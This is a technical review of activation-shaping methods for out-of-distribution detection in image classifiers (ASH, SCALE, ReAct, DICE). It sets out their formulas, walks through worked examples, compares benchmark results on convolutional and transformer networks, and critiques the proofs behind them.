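ASH, short for "activation shaping", first finds the $p$-th percentile of the image's own penultimate activations and sets every activation below it to zero. On ResNet-50, $p = 90$ leaves about 205 of the 2,048 activations. Djurisic and colleagues describe three ways to treat the survivors:

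- ASH-P (pruning) leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B (binarizing) replaces each of them with $s/n$, where $s$ is the sum of all activations before pruning and $n$ is the number of survivors.
- ASH-S (scaling) multiplies each of them by $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the sum of the activations before pruning divided by their sum afterwards.

In symbols, with $P_p(z)$ for the percentile, the scaling ratio is

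$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}, \qquad Q = \sum_{i} z_i, \qquad Q_p = \sum_{i:\, z_i > P_p(z)} z_i .$$

Suppose a layer has ten activations, (4, 3, 1, 0, …, 0), and only the top two are kept. ASH-P leaves them unchanged, which gives (4, 3, 0, …). ASH-B divides the original total of 8 equally between them, which gives (4, 4, 0, …). ASH-S multiplies them by $\exp(r) \approx 3.14$, where $r = 8/7$, which gives about (12.5, 9.4, 0, …).

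These are the averages on the four-dataset ImageNet suite:

| Method | Percentile | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ResNet-50 AUROC | MobileNetV2 FPR95 | MobileNetV2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 62.39% | 84.91% |
| ASH-P | 60 | 50.32% | 89.04% | 57.15% | 87.34% |
| ASH-B | 65 | 22.73% | 95.06% | 35.66% | 92.13% |
| ASH-S | 90 | 22.80% | 95.12% | 38.67% | 90.95% |

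On ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S both beat the combination of DICE and ReAct, which has an FPR95 of 27.25%. On MobileNetV2, the combination beats both, with an FPR95 of 31.64%.

ASH-B and ASH-S perform almost equally on average on ResNet-50, but they differ widely on individual datasets. ASH-S has an FPR95 of 11.93% on Textures, compared with 21.17% for ASH-B, but it is about 6 points worse on each of the two scene collections. Which version is better also depends on the network. On DenseNet-121, ASH-S at the 90th percentile lowered FPR95 from 50.40% to 30.30%, while ASH-B at the 65th percentile lowered it only to 47.08%. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the same settings lowered FPR95 from 54.33% to 52.09% with ASH-S and to 32.20% with ASH-B.

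ASH-S was the best of the three on the CIFAR datasets with a DenseNet-101, reducing average FPR95 from 26.55% to 15.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 41.40% on CIFAR-100. As with DICE, the Places365 scenes were an exception on CIFAR-10, and their FPR95 rose from 39.40% to 48.45%.

### Which parts of ASH matter

Djurisic and colleagues tested several variations of ASH, and some of the results are more useful than the headline averages for understanding why it works.

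The percentile threshold must be computed from each image's own activations. Replacing it with a single threshold computed from all the training data raised the FPR95 of ASH-S at the 90th percentile from 22.80% to 54.74%, close to that of the plain energy score. This may be because a fixed threshold makes $r$ depend on the overall size of an image's activations. Doubling them all would push more over the threshold and lower $r$. With a per-image percentile, doubling them doubles both sums in $r$ and leaves it unchanged.

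The exponential also matters, since multiplying the surviving activations by $r$ instead of $\exp(r)$ gave an FPR95 of 36.72%. Linear scaling restores each image's original total activation, whereas exponential scaling boosts images with a high $r$ much more. If two images have ratios of 3 and 2.5, the linear factor is 20% larger for the first image and the exponential factor is 65% larger.

Much of the useful information lies in which units are among an image's strongest, rather than in their exact values. Djurisic and colleagues replaced each surviving activation with a random number between 0 and 10. With pruning at the 65th percentile, FPR95 was still 45.37%, 13 points better than the unmodified energy score, and the network still classified 72.16% of ImageNet images correctly. The random version loses its advantage with heavier pruning. At the 90th percentile, its FPR95 was 59.35%, slightly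 worse than with no shaping.

Pruning reduces accuracy only slightly. The unmodified ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.98% for ASH-S at the 90th percentile and 74.12% for ASH-B at the 65th. At the 99th percentile, where only about 20 activations remain, ASH-S still reaches 64.98%. Without pruning, however, ASH-B sets every activation to the image's average, which leaves the classifier almost nothing to distinguish classes by.

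Djurisic and colleagues suggested that large networks produce redundant representations and that ASH removes this redundancy. They did not claim to know why ASH helps, and they ended the paper by asking others for better explanations.

### SCALE keeps every activation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, answered the call. They separated the two steps of ASH-S and concluded that the benefit comes from the scaling. Their method, SCALE, computes $r$ exactly as ASH-S does but then multiplies the whole vector by $\exp(r)$:

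$$f^{\text{SCALE}}(x) = W\bigl(e^{r} z\bigr) + b .$$

SCALE uses the percentile only to compute $r$. It keeps the small activations, so their contributions to the logits stay in the same proportion to those of the large ones.

Xu and colleagues say that this guarantees the same predicted class, because multiplying all logits by a positive number preserves their order. But SCALE multiplies only $Wz$, not the bias $b$, so the guarantee holds only if the biases are zero or equal. Suppose $Wz$ is 5.00 for class A and 5.04 for class B, and their biases are 0.10 and 0. Class A has the higher logit, 5.10 to 5.04. With a factor of 3, class B has the higher logit, 15.12 to 15.10. Such cases must be rare, or cancel out, because ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet is 76.18% both with and without SCALE. ASH-S, at the 85th percentile, lowers it to 75.51% in the same test. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution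 Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) avoids the problem by multiplying the full logits, including the bias.

### How exp(r) changes the ranking

For example, an ID image might have the ten activations (4, 3, 1, 0, …, 0), and an OOD image might have the more concentrated activations (8, 2, 0, …, 0). The top two again count as large.

| | Total $Q$ | Top two $Q_p$ | $r$ | $\exp(r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
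| Spread out: (4, 3, 1, 0, …) | 8 | 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 3.14 |
| Concentrated: (8, 2, 0, …) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.72 |

Ignoring the biases, suppose the largest logits are 10 for the spread-out ID image and 9 for the concentrated OOD image. SCALE raises them to 31.4 and 24.5, widening the gap from 1 to 6.9. Multiplying both logits by 2.72 would already widen the gap to 2.7, but this doesn't affect detection because it leaves the order of any two images unchanged. The other 4.2 points come from the difference in $r$, which can change the order. If the OOD image's logit had been 11 instead of 9, SCALE would have raised it to 29.9, moving it from above the ID image's logit to below it.

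The two factors differ by only about 15%, so an OOD image whose logit is more than 15% higher still has the higher logit after scaling. For example, if a class gives every unit a weight of 1, the logits equal the totals, 8 and 10. SCALE turns them into 25.1 and 27.2, which narrows the OOD image's lead from 25% to 8%.

The example uses the largest logit in place of the energy score, which is nearly exact once SCALE has acted. Kim and colleagues prove that, with zero bias and a positive largest logit, the share of the energy score due to that logit never falls as the factor grows. On ResNet-50 it accounts for at least 99.9% of the average score after scaling, for both ID and OOD images. With $\ell$ for the largest logit before scaling, the score is therefore close to $e^r \ell$. Taking logarithms, SCALE ranks images by roughly

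$$r + \log \ell .$$

A constant added to every image's $r$ would not affect this ranking, so SCALE's gain should come from the differences in $r$. Kim and colleagues' results on ResNet-50 support this. Over the five OpenOOD v1.5 test sets, the average AUROC is 83.71% for the energy score, 84.00% for the largest logit alone, and 90.24% for SCALE. Multiplying every image's activations by the same large factor would only bring the energy score's AUROC close to that of the largest logit.

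### Total activation and concentration

In the example, the OOD image has the larger total and the smaller $r$. The ratio $r$ does not depend on the total, because multiplying every activation by the same number changes the total but not the ratio. For instance, (4, 1, 0, …) has half the total of (8, 2, 0, …), but both give $r = 1$. Strong activations overall may therefore produce large logits, but they do not raise $r$.

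The ratio $r$ measures how much of the total activation lies outside the strongest units. If activations are rectified, the pruned ones cannot be negative, so $r$ is at least 1. It equals 1 when the strongest units hold all of the activation. When all units are about equally active, $r$ approaches $1/(1-p)$, with $p$ written as a fraction, or about 6.7 at the 85th percentile. Neither limit holds when activations can be negative.

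Concentration here means the share of total activation that lies in the units above the 85th percentile, about 307 units on ResNet-50. The ratio $r$ depends only on this share, not on how activation is distributed among those units. In a small example where the top two units are above the percentile, (8, 2, 0, …) and (5, 5, 0, …) both give a ratio of 1. A single extreme activation still usually lowers $r$, because it adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. Raising the 4 in (4, 3, 1, 0, …) to 14 changes $r$ from 8/7 to 18/17.

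### The proposition behind SCALE

SCALE helps if ID images usually have a larger $r$ than OOD images. Xu and colleagues derive this from two assumptions:

1. The activations of an image follow a rectified Gaussian distribution, as in the ReAct paper's model of ID images.
2. Before rectification, ID activations have a higher mean than OOD activations and the same variance.

The second assumption implies that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID images:

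$$\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sigma_{\text{ID}}} > \frac{\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma_{\text{OOD}}} .$$

Their Proposition 3.1 starts from this inequality. It states that, for some range of percentiles, the strongest activations make up a smaller share of the total in ID images:

$$\frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}} < \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}} .$$

The share is $1/r$, so this is the same as saying that $r$ is larger for ID images.

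A short calculation shows why. Write $\gamma = \mu/\sigma$ and let $p$ be a fraction. The average rectified activation is $\sigma[\gamma\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)]$. The strongest activations, which make up a fraction $1-p$ of the units, have an average of $\sigma[\gamma + C(p)]$, where

$$C(p) = \frac{\phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr)}{1-p}$$

is the mean of the top $1-p$ of a standard normal distribution. Dividing the two totals gives

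$$r \approx \frac{\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)}{(1-p)\,[\gamma + C(p)]} .$$

The standard deviation cancels, so only the ratio $\gamma$ remains. Differentiating shows that $r$ rises with $\gamma$ whenever $C(p) > \phi(\gamma)/\Phi(\gamma)$. This condition holds at every percentile whose threshold is above zero, so the proposition holds more widely than its wording suggests. The published proof is weaker than this calculation because it uses an approximation that is accurate only when $C(p)$ is small compared with $\gamma$, although the proposition requires a large $C(p)$.

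In the earlier ReAct example, $\mu$ was 0.5 for both groups, while $\sigma$ was 0.5 for ID images and 1 for OOD images, so $\gamma$ is 1 for ID images and 0.5 for OOD images.

| Percentile | $r$, ID | $r$, OOD | Advantage of the ID image, $\exp(r_{\text{ID}} - r_{\text{OOD}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 85 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 1.76 |
| 95 | 7.07 | 5.45 | 5.10 |

At the 85th percentile, SCALE would multiply the ID logits by 16.9 and the OOD logits by 9.6.

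The assumptions are less well supported than the algebra. To support the Gaussian shape, Xu and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each image's activations and averaged the p-values, getting 0.296 for ImageNet and between 0.083 and 0.262 for the OOD sets. They count any average above 0.05 as confirmation, but p-values average about 0.5 when the assumed distribution is correct, so these figures suggest a rough fit, and a poorer one for the OOD images. The proposition needs only the inequality between the ratios, not equal variances. Xu and colleagues plotted these ratios for ResNet-50, and ImageNet's was higher than that of every OOD set. However, Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the inequality fails in three of the four main OpenOOD setups.

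### Does pruning hurt?

Xu and colleagues reject pruning because of the same inequality. Pruning removes a share $1 - Q_p/Q$ of an image's total activation. If the strongest units hold less of the total in ID images, pruning removes a larger share from those images. In the illustration above, pruning at the 85th percentile removes 65% of the ID image's activation and 56% of the OOD image's. Xu and colleagues infer that ID energy scores fall by more, so the two groups overlap more. Scaling has the opposite effect because the relative increase $r - 1$ is larger for ID images.

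The ten-unit example is consistent with this as long as every weight is 1. Before shaping, the OOD image's logit is 25% higher than the ID image's. ASH-P widens the gap to 43% because pruning lowers only the ID image's logit. ASH-S also scales the pruned vectors, which brings the gap back to 24%, while SCALE reduces it to 8%.

The argument for scaling is much stronger than the argument against pruning. Multiplying a vector by $\exp(r)$ multiplies $Wz$ by the same factor, whatever the weights are. Pruning changes a logit by the weighted sum of the activations it removes, and that sum can be positive, negative or near zero. To argue against pruning, Xu and colleagues therefore rely on the ReAct paper's result linking changes in activations to changes in logits. That result holds only if the weights of a class have a positive sum, which ordinary training does not ensure.

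The experiments suggest that moderate pruning can help by itself, but adds little or does harm once activations are also scaled by $\exp(r)$. ASH-P, which only prunes, raised AUROC by almost 3 points over the energy score in Djurisic and colleagues' test on ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana also found a gain, from 84.03% to 85.44%, on the OpenOOD v1.5 sets. VRA, which adds a lower threshold to ReAct's cap, improved on the cap alone. In Xu and colleagues' plot, however, AUROC falls steadily as pruning alone removes more activations.

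SCALE, which keeps the small activations that ASH-S removes, mostly does better in direct comparisons. On the four-dataset suite with ResNet-50, SCALE has an average FPR95 of 20.05%, compared with 22.80% for ASH-S. It is 2 to 5 points better on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and 1 point worse on Textures. On CIFAR-10, ASH-S does worse than the energy score on the Places365 scenes, while SCALE does slightly better, with an FPR95 of 38.69% compared with 39.40% for the energy score.

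### The percentile

SCALE's only setting is the percentile. Xu and colleagues chose 85 on OpenOOD's validation data, so although the method needs no training statistics, tuning it still requires some OOD images. They report these averages for ResNet-50:

| Percentile | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no scaling | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| 65 | 79.31% | 94.43% |
| 75 | 80.41% | 95.61% |
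| 80 | 81.01% | 96.17% |
| 85 | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| 90 | 80.14% | 96.20% |
| 95 | 73.40% | 93.28% |

Performance improves slowly up to the 85th percentile and then drops. At the 95th percentile, near-OOD detection is worse than with no scaling. On the four-dataset suite, ASH-S is less sensitive at high percentiles, with an FPR95 of 25.97% at the 95th and 40.49% at the 99th.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to $C(p)$, which they say falls rapidly beyond about the 95th percentile. By definition, $C(p)$ cannot fall as $p$ increases, because the mean of the top 5% of a distribution is at least as high as the mean of the top 15%. It is 1.55 at the 85th percentile and 2.06 at the 95th.

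Their other explanation is more convincing. As the percentile rises, fewer activations determine $Q_p$ (only about 102 on ResNet-50 at the 95th percentile), so $r$ becomes less reliable. The exponential magnifies these errors. In the illustrative table, the ID image's advantage grows from 1.76 at the 85th percentile to 5.10 at the 95th. Differences in $r$ then outweigh most differences in the logits, so the logit can no longer compensate when $r$ is wrong for a particular image.

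### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 gives a more detailed comparison on ResNet-50:

| AUROC | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.08% | 73.02% | 74.72% | 77.35% |
| NINCO (near) | 79.70% | 81.73% | 84.54% | 85.37% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 90.63% | 96.34% | 97.72% | 98.02% |
| Textures (far) | 88.70% | 92.79% | 97.87% | 97.63% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 89.06% | 91.87% | 93.82% | 93.95% |
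| Near-OOD average | 75.89% | 77.38% | 79.63% | 81.36% |
| Far-OOD average | 89.47% | 93.67% | 96.47% | 96.53% |

SCALE's lead over ASH-S comes almost entirely from the near-OOD sets, especially SSB-hard. On far-OOD data the two are practically level.

The SCALE paper uses both definitions of FPR95, so its figures are not all comparable. For the energy score on iNaturalist, it reports 31.33% in its OpenOOD results and 55.72% in its results for the older suite, with almost the same AUROC. The first figure appears to follow OpenOOD's convention, which counts OOD images as positives. Under that convention, SCALE lowers FPR95 from 68.56% to 59.76% on near-OOD data and from 38.40% to 16.53% on far-OOD data. Kim and colleagues count ID images as positives and find the same order of methods, with averages over all five sets of 38.97% for SCALE, 40.20% for ASH-S and 64.91% for the energy score.

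Xu and colleagues also used the factor $\exp(r)$ in training. Their method, ISH, fine-tunes a network for ten epochs and multiplies each image's contribution to the updates of the final weights by this factor, so images with a high $r$ count for more. With SCALE as the detector, near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.36% to 84.01%. Ten extra epochs of ordinary training alone raised it to 82.67%, so ISH accounts for about half of the gain.

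### Why ReAct and ASH do not contradict each other

ReAct caps the largest activations, while ASH keeps only the largest and often increases them. Both improve detection on the same ResNet-50, which seems odd if large activations indicate unfamiliar images.

Which units have large activations reveals much about an image's class, which is why the network can lose 90% of its activations and still classify almost as well as before. How far those activations exceed their usual level gives some evidence of whether the image is familiar. ReAct removes this excess but mostly preserves the information about class, because a capped unit remains among the largest. ASH also preserves the class information, because it selects units by their rank within the image.

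ASH-B then flattens the peak by giving all survivors the same value, so (8, 2, 0, …) becomes (5, 5, 0, …). ASH-S keeps the peak but gives the image a smaller multiplier, because extra activation in a strong unit enlarges $Q_p$ and lowers $r$. SCALE penalizes a peak in the same way. With a cap of 4, ReAct would leave (4, 3, 1, 0, …) unchanged and reduce (8, 2, 0, …) to (4, 2, 0, …). Like SCALE, it would lower the OOD image's activations relative to the ID image's.

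Both methods exploit a pattern measured on ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations and averaged them across images at each rank. OOD images had higher activations than ImageNet images at the top ranks and lower ones further down. ReAct acts on the highest activations, and $r$ compares the strongest units with the rest. In their later paper on logit scaling, Djurisic and colleagues give the same two reasons for using the ratio: OOD images produce abnormally high activations, and the strongest activations carry the information most useful for the task.

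The two theories also make more similar assumptions than they appear to. The ReAct paper assumes that OOD activations have a wider spread, whereas the SCALE paper assumes that they have a lower mean and the same spread. When the mean is positive, either change lowers $\mu/\sigma$, and the proposition requires only that. Mondal and colleagues derive both kinds of shaping from a single objective. Their framework yields ReAct's clipping, and it also yields the pruning of small values when the OOD distribution has heavier tails.

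If ReAct and ASH exploit the same pattern, combining them should add little. Djurisic and colleagues tested the combination on ResNet-50, using ReAct with a cap of 1 and ASH-S at the 90th percentile. It had an FPR95 of 24.88%, better than ReAct's 31.43% but slightly worse than the 22.80% of ASH-S alone.

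## What happens to the gains on transformers and other layer-normalized models?

The papers that introduced the four methods tested them mainly on convolutional networks. In later comparisons on transformers and other layer-normalized networks, ASH usually ranks OOD images above ID images, SCALE often does worse than the plain energy score, and DICE's results vary from network to network. ReAct usually still improves on the energy score, but the energy score is weak on these networks, and ReAct often only matches MSP, which needs no tuning.

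### The first broad comparison

*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested ReAct, DICE and ASH on eight ImageNet classifiers. Two, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, use batch normalization. The other six (two ViTs, two Swins and two MLP-Mixers) use layer normalization. An MLP-Mixer splits an image into patches as a transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

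The OOD data consisted of the four sets of the older ImageNet suite plus OpenImage-O, Species, ImageNet-O and the handwritten digits of MNIST. These are the average AUROCs:

| Network | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.26% | 81.01% | 86.54% | 83.64% | 83.00% | 88.62% | 90.25% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.41% | 82.83% | 85.37% | 84.63% | 83.84% | 88.28% | 88.24% |
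| ViT-B/16 | 77.40% | 67.65% | 76.86% | 71.32% | 21.17% | 46.68% | 18.52% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.40% | 70.11% | 81.07% | 67.08% | 20.27% | 38.95% | 18.61% |
| Swin-S | 80.89% | 75.95% | 85.10% | 49.06% | 21.78% | 36.54% | 18.26% |
| Swin-B | 77.26% | 60.14% | 80.10% | 50.10% | 22.11% | 49.85% | 19.27% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 80.31% | 78.42% | 77.18% | 80.60% | 35.85% | 21.73% | 33.91% |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 79.93% | 79.01% | 78.32% | 80.75% | 29.69% | 83.15% | 19.29% |

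ASH-S has the highest AUROC on ResNet-50 (90.25%) and the lowest on ViT-B/16 (18.52%). Zhao and colleagues observe that the shaping methods that do best on convolutional networks tend to do worst on the other networks.

Including ImageNet-O raises ASH-S's average lead over the energy score on ResNet-50 from 6.9 to 9.2 points. Its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently misclassifies them, and the energy score reaches an AUROC of only 41.92% on them, compared with 67.51% for ASH-S. The reversal on ViT-B/16 doesn't depend on any one set, since ASH-S's AUROC stays below 30% on all eight.

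A more serious objection is that poor settings could have caused the failures. Zhao and colleagues kept the original papers' settings for every network, though those settings had been chosen on convolutional networks.

### Tuning each network separately

Two papers from 2026 tuned the methods for each network and used the five test sets of OpenOOD v1.5. Kim and colleagues chose the setting with the highest AUROC on OpenOOD's validation images, which include OOD images. They tried caps at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles for ReAct, and seven percentiles from 65 to 95 for ASH-S and SCALE.

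Their test includes three networks not yet mentioned in this report. SwinV2-B is a revised version of Swin. DeiT3-B is a ViT of the same size as ViT-B/16, trained with a different recipe. BEiTv2-B is a transformer trained first to fill in hidden parts of images and then to classify images. All the networks in the test were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| AUROC | MSP | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | ASH-S |
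|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.21% | 83.71% | 86.92% | 90.24% | 89.53% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62% | 72.05% | 78.71% | 68.31% | 22.89% |
| Swin-B | 79.33% | 64.20% | 81.47% | 63.58% | 23.63% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.75% | 72.82% | 84.87% | 51.24% | 20.41% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33% | 57.63% | 80.10% | 64.32% | 26.60% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01% | 77.71% | 74.73% | 80.49% | 52.26% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81% | 78.72% | 84.94% | 66.84% | 20.13% |

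Guglielmo and Masana add results for DICE and the other two versions of ASH. They tuned the existing methods on held-out OOD data and report each at its best setting:

| AUROC | Energy | DICE | ASH-P | ASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 83.80% | 85.44% | 88.75% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 75.53% | 22.32% | 52.57% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 57.78% | 31.68% | 31.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 58.10% | 16.89% | 65.33% |

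Where the two papers overlap, on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, their AUROCs for the energy score, ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE differ by less than 2 points.

ASH-S still performed poorly after tuning. Its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is 22.89% with a tuned percentile and 18.52% with the original one, though the two figures come from different test sets. On five of the six layer-normalized networks, the search chose the 65th percentile for ASH-S, the lightest pruning available. For SCALE, it chose one of the two ends of the range on five of the six.

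A wider search could have limited the drop in performance by finding settings that effectively disable the methods. If a method keeps every activation when it computes $Q_p$, then $r = 1$ for every image, and the method ranks images much as the energy score or the largest logit does. On these networks, that ranking would beat ASH-S by a wide margin.

### ASH ranks images backwards

An AUROC near 20% means that the OOD image has the higher score in about four of every five ID-OOD pairs. ASH-P and ASH-S usually score OOD images higher than ID images on nearly every layer-normalized ImageNet classifier in the three papers. The exception is DeiT3-B, where ASH-S performs close to chance.

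The reversal is most complete on OOD images that are easy to detect with ordinary scores, such as those in iNaturalist. On ConvNeXt-B, Kim and colleagues report an AUROC for ASH-S of 4.49% on iNaturalist and 33.64% on SSB-hard. On ViT-B/16, the figures are 9.75% and 34.41%. ASH-S therefore still separates iNaturalist images from in-distribution images well, but it usually ranks the iNaturalist images as more in-distribution.

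Reversing the score would turn 4.49% into 95.51%, higher than MSP's 89.51% on iNaturalist with the same network. But a reversed ASH-S would average only 73.4% on ConvNeXt-B and 77.1% on ViT-B/16 over the five sets, and MSP beats it on both. Reversal would also ruin the detector on ResNet-50, so a user would need OOD examples to find out which networks require it.

ASH-B's performance varies widely between models. Its ranking is reversed on ConvNeXt-T and close to chance on ViT-B/16, but on ConvNeXt-B it beats the energy score by 6 points. The difference is even larger between the two MLP-Mixers, where ASH-B with the same percentile has an AUROC of 21.73% on the smaller model and 83.15% on the larger one. Nobody has explained why it does so well on the larger Mixer, where it beats every other method that Zhao and colleagues tested.

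Comparing methods narrows down which step causes the reversal. ASH-P only prunes, and it fails as badly as ASH-S, which also scales. SCALE only scales, and its average AUROC never falls below 50% on these networks. VRA, the method that adds a lower threshold to ReAct's cap, points the same way:

| AUROC | ReAct | VRA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.92% | 87.69% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.71% | 41.40% |
| Swin-B | 81.47% | 71.80% |
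| SwinV2-B | 84.87% | 77.49% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.10% | 69.10% |
| DeiT3-B | 74.73% | 41.36% |
| BEiTv2-B | 84.94% | 38.95% |

In this test by Kim and colleagues, VRA set at least half of the activations to zero. This improved results slightly on ResNet-50 but worsened them by 7 to 46 points on all six layer-normalized networks. Pruning therefore causes most of the harm, and on these networks it removes negative activations as well as small positive ones.

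### SCALE often falls below the energy score

SCALE lowers the energy score's AUROC on four of the six layer-normalized networks. The loss is 21.6 points on SwinV2-B, 11.9 on BEiTv2-B, 3.7 on ViT-B/16 and 0.6 on Swin-B. Guglielmo and Masana also found that AUROC fell from 69.36% to 60.10% on ConvNeXt-T and from 78.08% to 71.23% on Swin-T, a small Swin.

The two gains are on ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B, and the ConvNeXt-B gain is largely due to a low baseline. On Textures, the energy score with ConvNeXt-B is no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49.12%. SCALE raises this to 69.53%, which is still below the 72.53% that MSP reaches on the same images. SCALE therefore shows a gain on the larger ConvNeXt and a loss on the smaller one, although its AUROC differs by only about 5 points between them.

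The gain on DeiT3-B is more convincing. SCALE improves on the energy score on four of the five test sets, and on Textures it also beats MSP, 85.77% to 82.91%. But SCALE's average is 2.5 points below MSP's. On the other five networks, MSP leads SCALE by 12 to 31 points.

DeiT3-B has nearly the same architecture as ViT-B/16, but SCALE raises the energy score's AUROC on DeiT3-B and lowers it on ViT-B/16, while ReAct does the opposite. ASH-S has an AUROC near 50% on one model and below 50% on the other. A shaping method's effect therefore can't be predicted only from the fact that a network is a layer-normalized transformer, and the way the network was trained must matter too.

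### DICE depends on the network

DICE beats the energy score on ViT-B/16 in both papers that tested this pairing, by 3.7 points in one and 3.2 in the other. On the larger ViT-L/16, it does 3 points worse than the energy score. It fails on every Swin model tested, where AUROC falls from 75.95% to 49.06% on Swin-S, from 60.14% to 50.10% on Swin-B and from 78.08% to 55.66% on Swin-T.

On Swin-T, the result also depends heavily on the OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana report an AUROC of 77.03% on Textures, just below the energy score's 78.96%, but only 46.82% on iNaturalist, where the energy score reaches 85.13%. On ConvNeXt, the result is also below the energy score, by almost 12 points for the small version and 1 point for the large one, where the energy score was already poor.

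Surprisingly, DICE reduces FPR95 from 87.86% to 57.12% on the smaller MLP-Mixer and from 84.60% to 61.98% on the larger one, although it raises AUROC by only about 2 points. These are the lowest FPR95 values that Zhao and colleagues found for the two networks.

DICE's gain on ResNet-50 is also smaller than its original results suggest. On OpenOOD v1.5, DICE does not improve the average AUROC. It gains 2 to 3 points on iNaturalist and Textures, but loses as much or more on NINCO and SSB-hard. Whether its gain disappears on other networks therefore depends partly on whether the test datasets show a gain on ResNet-50.

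### Does ReAct's gain shrink?

ReAct has the most favorable record of the four. It raises the energy score's AUROC on five of the six layer-normalized networks in Kim and colleagues' test, four of the six in Zhao and colleagues' test, and all four that Guglielmo and Masana tried. How the size of the gain compares with the gain on ResNet-50 depends on the baseline:

| Change in AUROC, in points | ReAct minus energy | ReAct minus MSP | Energy minus MSP |
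|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +3.2 | +5.7 | +2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | +6.7 | −1.9 | −8.6 |
| Swin-B | +17.3 | +2.1 | −15.1 |
| SwinV2-B | +12.1 | +3.1 | −8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | +22.5 | −0.2 | −22.7 |
| DeiT3-B | −3.0 | −8.3 | −5.3 |
| BEiTv2-B | +6.2 | +1.1 | −5.1 |

ReAct's gain over the energy score is larger on most of these six networks than on ResNet-50, averaging 10.3 points compared with 3.2. ReAct beats MSP by 5.7 points on ResNet-50 but trails it by an average of 0.7 points on these six. The results in the 2024 comparison are similar, with average gains of 7.9 points over the energy score and 0.7 over MSP.

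The last column shows why the two answers differ. ReAct's gain over MSP equals its gain over the energy score plus the energy score's lead over MSP. On ResNet-50 that lead is positive, so ReAct gains more over MSP than over the energy score. On ConvNeXt-B, the energy score is 22.7 points behind MSP, and ReAct recovers 22.5 of them.

Comparing ReAct with the energy score isolates the effect of the cap, because everything else in the detector stays the same. Comparing it with MSP shows whether the cap is worth using, because MSP takes almost no extra computation and has no setting to tune. Measured against MSP, ReAct is worth using on the two Swins, brings a small gain on BEiTv2-B, makes no difference on ConvNeXt-B, and does worse on ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B.

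On DeiT3-B, ReAct does worse than the energy score on all five test sets. The search included caps as high as the 99th percentile, which would have changed few activations, but it selected the 95th. Weak tuning could explain some of the loss, but results on the validation images did not suggest that a higher cap would work better.

ReAct also never beats MSP on SSB-hard on these six networks. Its advantages on the Swins and BEiTv2-B come mostly from far-OOD images. On SwinV2-B, for example, ReAct leads MSP by 5.7 points on OpenImage-O and 5.0 on Textures but trails it by 0.5 on SSB-hard.

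### Why the energy score is a weak baseline here

The energy score, the largest logit and MSP are related by an exact formula:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) .$$

It follows from dividing every term in the energy score's sum by the largest one. In the earlier example with logits (2, 0, 0), the largest logit is 2 and the MSP is 0.79. Since $-\log 0.79 \approx 0.24$, the energy score is about $2 + 0.24 = 2.24$.

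The second term is larger when the model is less confident, so if two images have the same largest logit, the energy score ranks the one with the *lower* MSP as more familiar. This does little harm when the largest logits of ID images are much higher than those of OOD images. On ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana measured a mean energy score of 17.2 for ImageNet images and 12.3 for OOD images. If the largest logits of the two groups are closer together, the second term can cancel much of the difference.

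The results fit this account. On all six layer-normalized networks, MSP has the highest AUROC, the largest logit comes second and the energy score comes last. On ConvNeXt-B, the three values are 80.33%, 73.80% and 57.63%. On ResNet-50, MSP comes last and the other two are nearly equal.

All three papers pair the existing shaping methods with the energy score, as the papers that introduced them did, but it is the weakest of the three scores on these networks. A large gain over it can mean that shaping has corrected a weakness in the score, and the biggest gains occur where the energy score is worst. ReAct adds 22.5 points on ConvNeXt-B and 17.3 on Swin-B, the two networks on which the energy score has an AUROC below 65%.

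MSP is not the upper limit either. The Mahalanobis distance, a much older detector, measures how far an image's penultimate activations lie from the average activations of each class. Kim and colleagues report these results:

| AUROC | Mahalanobis | MSP | ReAct | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.58% | 81.21% | 86.92% | 90.24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.77% | 80.62% | 78.71% | 68.31% |
| Swin-B | 86.74% | 79.33% | 81.47% | 63.58% |
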